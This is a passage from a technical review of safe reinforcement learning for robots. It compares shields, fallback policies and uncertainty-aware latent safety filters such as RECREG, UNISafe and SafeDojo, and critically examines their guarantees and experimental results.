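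SBSRL's bound on the number of episodes needed for near-optimal performance grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward, so halving ε at least quadruples the bound. Neither the theorem that gives this bound nor SBSRL's safety theorem covers a cost limit of zero, because both require slack in the cost constraint.

### A limit on the chance of harm

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) replace the limit on expected cost with a limit on the probability of a violation. They train a task policy to maximise reward and, at the same time, a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. For each action the task policy proposes, a check called a shield estimates the probability of a violation if the robot takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the probability is too high, the backup policy acts instead.

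The shield keeps the total risk of an episode below ε by dividing ε among the steps. With ε = 1% and 100 steps, an even split allows each action a risk of 0.01%. These allowances add up to 1%, so the episode has at least a 99% chance of being safe, however unsafe the task policy is. The backup policy has to be within the 1% limit at the start, but it doesn't have to be the safest possible. As the backup policy improves, the shield allows more of the task policy's actions. An even split is usually too cautious, so Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a version that deducts only the immediate risk of each action from the remaining allowance.

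When the shield knows the exact transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first episode. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this version with ProbShield, another method for known dynamics, on four small tasks:

| Task | Required chance of no violation | RECREG, measured | ProbShield, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 96% | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| BridgeCrossing | 95% | 100% | 97.8% |
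| ColourBomb | 99% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| MiniPacman | 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

RECREG earned more reward on all four. Its one shortfall, on MediaStreaming, is within the reported error of 0.9 percentage points. But about one episode in 20 there still contained a violation, because the method aims to meet the safety requirement rather than maximize safety.

When the dynamics are unknown, the shield has to estimate transition probabilities by counting. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how many visits to each state-action pair are enough for the guarantee. This number grows with the square of H/ε′, where H is the number of steps within which danger must become apparent and ε′ is the allowed error. For 64 states, four actions, a horizon of 10 steps, 100-step episodes with a total risk of 1%, and 95% confidence, their formula gives a worst-case figure of more than a trillion visits per pair. In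 their experiments with small environments, the learned shields met the safety requirement in almost all cases, and most of the failures were in the larger of these environments.

The count applies to every pair, including the dangerous ones, which is more worrying for safety. A robot would have to drive off the staircase as often as it drives across the floor to satisfy the theorem, and the proof offers no protection until it has. The robot could fall in a simulator instead, but the counts would then come from the simulator, and any mismatch with the real staircase would carry over to the shield.

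Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version of RECREG on DreamerV3's world model. It repeatedly simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy and averages the predicted risk. They tested it on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. One set of safety rules required the submarine to avoid enemies, never run out of oxygen, and surface only with a diver on board. RECREG earned more reward than the other DreamerV3-based agents, with a low but nonzero violation rate. Its guarantee carries over to this version only if the world model is accurate enough, which the experiment did not establish.

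The formal problem also excludes a risk limit of exactly zero. The shield accepts an action only if its risk is strictly below the limit, so with a limit of zero it would reject every action the task policy proposed. The robot would then always follow its backup policy, as SOOPER would.

### What makes the fallback safe?

Switching to a fallback policy ensures safety only if the fallback itself is safe. SOOPER's safety proof assumes that its fallback stays within the cost limit under every model the prior knowledge allows. Its proof about reward also requires the fallback to be at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state. This includes states the fallback would never reach by itself, such as a tight corner that the learned policy enters at speed. A fallback trained on cautious driving may have no experience of recovering from there.

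Latyshev and colleagues drop the requirement that the fallback be safe in advance. SPOWL trains the cautious policy at the same time as the world model, and a planner tries to improve on the policy. The planner runs the policy in the model and averages the predicted reward and cost. It uses these averages instead of a fixed cost threshold, looking for plans that are at least as good on both. If it finds none, it keeps to the action sequences the policy generated.

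Switching between the planner and the policy works well for learning. In Latyshev and colleagues' tests, the adaptive threshold avoided the problems they had found with fixed ones, and the agent used planned actions more than 60% of the time. On the Push task, switching worked much better than using either the planner or the policy alone. On the four-legged Doggo robot, the policy was more useful than the planner early in training.

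But the threshold is relative to the policy's own predicted cost, so if that cost is 20, a plan with a predicted cost of 19 passes. Early in training, the agent may therefore have no safe option to fall back on. Latyshev and colleagues describe the policy as unaffected by errors in the model's predictions, which is true when it picks an action, because it doesn't simulate the future first. During training, though, it learns from internal states that the model predicts and from a cost critic that shares those states. If a hazard is missing from both, the policy and the plan would look equally safe.

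The same concern applies to a fallback trained on recorded data. SOOPER can start with such a fallback, and did so successfully in a version of Safety Gym's Goal task, using two million recorded steps. But if a hazard is missing from the recordings, the fallback may run into it, and a cost estimate trained on the same data may not predict the danger.

A hand-written fallback such as braking doesn't have to share the model's mistakes, but the agent still has to know when to use it and whether it will work. For example, a robot that normally stops in four time steps may need ten on ice. Some methods simply assume the fallback always works. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* criticises one called MASE for relying on an emergency stop that can freeze the situation in any state. A slow robot in an empty warehouse comes close to having such a stop, but stopping a car in motorway traffic is dangerous,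 and a drone falls if it cuts its motors.

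## Do these safeguards hold in situations outside the training data?

Researchers usually test safeguards such as pessimism and fallback policies in the same kind of environment that supplied the training data. A deployed robot will eventually encounter conditions that data doesn't cover, such as a rearranged room, a freshly polished floor or an unfamiliar object. Its safety then depends on whether it can detect that its model has become unreliable while there is still time to act.

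### What the agent can notice

In a rearranged room, the objects are familiar and only their positions are new. If the model generalises to the new layout, its uncertainty should stay low and the robot can carry on. If the model predicts poorly for an unusual combination of obstacles, the networks in an ensemble have a fair chance of disagreeing, in which case the robot can take another route.

Changed dynamics are harder to detect. If someone polishes the floor overnight, the camera may show the same room as before, and the robot gives the same commands. Every network in the ensemble then receives familiar inputs and predicts the old stopping distance with low uncertainty. Uncertainty may rise if the change is visible, as with a puddle. Otherwise, the robot can detect the change only by moving and ending up somewhere the model didn't predict. It can then slow down and stay farther from obstacles.

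Whether these safeguards work against a new kind of hazard depends largely on whether it looks unfamiliar. If a robot has never seen a staircase, its networks may disagree about what happens at the edge, so it can stay away without knowing that a fall would damage it. But the robot gets no warning from a rotten grate that looks like a sturdy one, and by the two-worlds argument, no method can detect the danger from the same data. The robot also gets no warning if its model loses the hazard when compressing the camera image.

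### Latent safety filters

A safety filter, like RECREG's shield, replaces another policy's action when that action is too dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that works in a world model's latent space, the set of its possible internal states. The filter can therefore handle failures that are hard to express as positions and distances, such as spilling the contents of a bag. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on successes, random movements and unsafe demonstrations, and trained a classifier to recognise failure.

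Let ℓ(z) be the classifier's score for internal state z, negative for a failure and positive otherwise. The filter learns a value V by repeating the update

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(\hat z')\Big\}$$

where ẑ′ is the state that the model predicts after action a. This is much like PROCO's calculation of infeasible states with the signs reversed, but without a worst case over several models. A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does.

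Before each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action leads to. If V at that state is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest V.

One confident wrong prediction can defeat this filter. Suppose a robot is moving too fast to stop before the edge of a platform, so every action ends in a fall and the true V is negative. If the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for just one action, the maximum selects that action and the estimated V becomes positive. The filter then doesn't keep the robot out of this state. If it does intervene, the fallback chooses the action that the model is wrong about. As with model exploitation in planning, the danger grows with the number of options, because each one is another chance for such an error.

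The filter and its fallback can fail together because they rely on the same model. Wang and colleagues warn of such common-mode failures in systems whose parts share training data and internal representations.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car that drives at a constant speed and can only steer. The training recordings never showed the car entering a rectangular danger zone. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into the zone, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere.

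### Treating high uncertainty as failure

Seo and colleagues' own filter, UNISafe, counts high uncertainty as a failure in itself. It replaces the classifier's score with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\}$$

where u is the model's uncertainty about the latest step, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling constant. The new score is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds ε. The update for V then carries the warning backwards, so the fallback can take over while the robot still has time to turn away from unfamiliar territory.

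CAP penalizes any uncertainty, but UNISafe ignores uncertainty below the threshold when deciding whether a state is a failure, so a robot in a familiar situation can be classified as safe.

UNISafe measures u with an ensemble of networks that each predict the next internal state as a bell curve. It calculates the spread of the pooled predictions and subtracts the average spread of the individual predictions. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because the outcome is random but the situation is familiar. If each network predicts a narrow range in a different place, u is large.

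The measure has to take the action into account. If the model wrongly predicts that a car will jump out of a danger zone, the predicted state looks ordinary, so a check on that state alone misses the error. In Seo and colleagues' tests of a different measure, a filter recognised 56% of unsafe states when the measure used only the state, and 87% when it also included the action.

#### Setting the threshold

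Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, a method that uses past scores to find a limit that new ones will rarely exceed. Suppose a team holds back 99 recorded runs and scores each for uncertainty. If a new run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest of the old scores is at most 5%. This bound holds for any model and any distribution of scores. But the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the hundred was equally likely beforehand. A run on a floor polished after the other 99 were recorded breaks this condition, because it could only have come last.

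UNISafe scores each held-out run by a high percentile of its uncertainty and applies this rule across runs. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms, meaning that uncertainty will seldom exceed the threshold in a new run that resembles the old ones. A limit on missed alarms would matter more for safety, but Seo and colleagues have no labelled examples of unfamiliar situations for calibrating one.

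#### How well UNISafe works

In one test with the simulated car, the danger zone covered the outer parts of the map, and none of the 1,000 recorded trajectories entered it. With its calibrated threshold, UNISafe recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states. The test favoured the method, however, because the region without data was exactly the dangerous one.

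A harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter that ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
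| UNISafe with ordinary ensemble disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe cut the failure rate in half, but the arm still failed one time in five. The version that used ordinary disagreement failed slightly less often but left many more attempts unfinished. The training data included failures and came from the same policy that the filter supervised, so this experiment tests situations with little training data more than new kinds of hazard.

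Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, using 720 training recordings, 90 of them failures. They replayed 50 sequences of commands that had brought down the tower. The tower collapsed in fewer replays with UNISafe than with the filter that ignores uncertainty.

An unfamiliar appearance doesn't always trigger the safety filter. Seo and Nakamura (2025) explain on the *UNISafe* web page that blocks in new colours need not raise uncertainty if the model still predicts them well. If the model predicts them poorly, the robot halts.

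Seo and colleagues do not claim zero failures. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances occur, which rules out the polished floor. They also note that the model can be wrong about situations that resemble its training data, where uncertainty may stay low.

### Measuring errors during operation

*When World Models Lie* tests UNISafe under changed dynamics. A simulated car learned from 1,500 trajectories and then entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's uncertainty was about the same inside the zone as outside and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

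The paper's own filter measures how wrong the model has just been. At each step, the world model predicts an internal state ẑ, and after the robot has moved, the encoder infers a state z from the new observation. The distance between the two is the prediction error. The filter collects these errors, derives a radius q from them, and judges the next action by the worst value within that radius of the predicted state:

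$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q}V(z)$$

Small errors keep the radius small and interfere little with the robot. The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. The radius grew, the worst-case value fell, and the fallback steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

#### What adaptive guarantees cover

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which doesn't require conditions to stay the same. It aims for a chosen share α of misses, where a miss is a step whose error exceeds the radius. After each step it updates a working value

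$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

where miss is 1 or 0, and sets the next radius so that roughly a share α_{t+1} of past errors would exceed it. With the paper's settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working value by 0.04, which makes the radius larger. A step without a miss raises it by 0.01.

With these settings, the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T, no matter how conditions change. After 1,000 steps, at most 21.7% of steps can be misses, but all of the first 21 steps could be misses without violating the bound. The method responds to a miss only after it happens, so it controls how often misses occur over time but can't rule out the first one. Most misses are harmless, but the guarantee would still hold if the first one were a collision.

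The filter also caps the radius, because a very large radius would include internal states that don't correspond to anything real. Ordinary conformal prediction sets the cap, so new runs must again resemble the calibration runs. With the settings for the real robot, the combined theorem guarantees only that the fraction of steps with misses is at most 0.45 + 17/T, with a probability of at least 75%. According to the paper, the filter itself can break this resemblance, because the calibration runs may not contain the recovery movements it triggers.

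#### Tests with robot arms

In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The experiment either changed the model's time step or delayed its camera images. In these conditions, the new filter had the highest success rate, while UNISafe failed least often but frequently stalled. Both changes represent real sources of error, but they affect the model's timing and inputs rather than the physics of the scene.

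A real robot arm then used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a run failed if the tomato landed outside. The experiment replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented a significant number of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many failures, but the other two prevented few. UNISafe could detect this case because the action was unusual. When camera images were delayed by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second, UNISafe's uncertainty responded weakly, and the best older filter prevented half as many failures as the new one.

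The model was not retrained on data from the changed conditions in any of these tests. The new filter needs only the observations that arrive while the robot works, but its extra search makes it slower. It averaged 39.6 milliseconds per step on a high-end graphics card, compared with 17.4 for UNISafe. This was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second, which has 67 milliseconds per step, but it would be too slow for a robot that acts 60 times a second.

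The filter can fail in two ways that faster hardware wouldn't fix. If the encoder omits a vase from the internal state, the predicted and inferred states can match perfectly while both show an empty floor. Checking the worst nearby state also helps only if V rates that state as dangerous. A filter that hasn't learned that grates can collapse may search the whole radius and find no state that triggers a stop.

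### Training for a new setting

If the robot can practise in the new setting, it can correct the model and policy instead of only becoming more cautious. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *FOSP*, using a real robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. They trained a world model and policy on 200 recordings, 50 of which included contact with an obstacle. They then changed the shape of the obstacles or the target, or added obstacles, and let the robot learn from new attempts.

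FOSP keeps the original policy unchanged and trains a second one alongside it. The robot chooses between the actions that the two propose, favouring high estimated reward and low estimated cost. At first, both estimates come from the old data, so they may not reflect the new obstacles. Cao and colleagues ran 20 tests of each task before, during and after 40 training updates:

| New task | Collisions before | Collisions during | Collisions after | Success before | Success after |
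|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Fine-tuning on a small amount of new data reduced the number of tests with a collision from 32 to 14 out of 60 across the three tasks. But the robot also collided in 25 of the 60 tests during fine-tuning, so it learned partly from the collisions it was supposed to avoid. Cao and colleagues conclude that FOSP completes these tasks safely. That is a generous reading, because the robot still hit an obstacle in nearly a quarter of its tests after fine-tuning.

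In simulation, by contrast, FOSP reached average costs between 0.07 and 2.1 per episode on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks after fine-tuning. But there the agent fine-tuned for half a million steps on the same tasks that supplied its recorded data.

#### SafeDojo's unseen layouts

*SafeDojo* (June 2026) tests the opposite case, in which the agent gets no data from the new layouts. It improves a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It trains this model inside a video world model that predicts what the camera would show. A separate network estimates the chance of contact with an obstacle at each step, and a Lagrange multiplier limits the average of these estimates over the 16 riskiest steps.

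For each of four groups of tasks, the world model and the contact estimator learned from 1,500 simulated recordings, half of them with collisions. In the training layouts, the obstacles stood close to the target object. In the unseen layouts, they stood further away but in the robot's path. The table compares SafeDojo with its starting policy, with SafeVLA, which trains under a cost limit without a world model, and with AEGIS, which filters actions using the measured geometry of the scene. The collision figures are averages of the paper's results for 16 tasks:

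| Method | Collisions, training layouts | Collisions, unseen layouts | Safe success, training layouts | Safe success, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| SafeVLA | 28.8% | 24.1% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 27.3% | 26.3% | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| AEGIS | 18.5% | 11.5% | 28.5% | 30.5% |

SafeDojo reduced collisions by about nine percentage points relative to the starting policy in the training layouts, but by only three in the unseen ones. Its collision rates were similar in the two settings, but the unseen layouts were easier for the starting policy, so the similar rates don't show that its safety training carried over fully. Its lead over SafeVLA in safe success shrank from 8.25 points in the training layouts to 0.12 in the unseen ones. The smaller lead would be a single episode if each task had 50 trials, as the percentages suggest. AEGIS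 collided least but completed only about a third of the tasks.

SafeDojo's imagined cost was 0.101, about half its limit of 0.2. The paper cautions that this doesn't establish that the policy meets a cost limit in deployment.

For the tests on real robot arms, the agent did receive 50 collision-free demonstrations per task from the new setting. It completed 70% of 50 trials without touching the obstacle, compared with 36% for SafeVLA. This is encouraging because the agent could adapt without real collisions to learn from. But all its examples of collisions came from simulation, so the method relies on real collisions resembling simulated ones. The paper also urges caution about these results because there were only ten trials per task.

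### Before the first accident

A robot that adapts to its prediction errors can avoid harm if its first errors are harmless. Suppose it drives at 1 metre per second and needs 25 cm to stop on a dry floor. On ice, it brakes a quarter as hard and needs a metre. If it first brakes 30 cm from a wall, it may notice the error at once, but it will still hit the wall at about 0.84 metres per second. If it had tested its brakes in the middle of the room, the same error would have done no damage, and it could then have braked early enough to stop before the wall.

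Whether such a test is possible depends on the hazard. Grip affects every movement and stale camera images cause errors throughout a task, so a robot can test for both far from anything fragile. It can respond to an unfamiliar object even earlier, by keeping away as soon as uncertainty rises, if the object looks unfamiliar and the robot has somewhere safe to go. Neither response helps on the rotten grate, because the model may predict every step correctly until the grate gives way.
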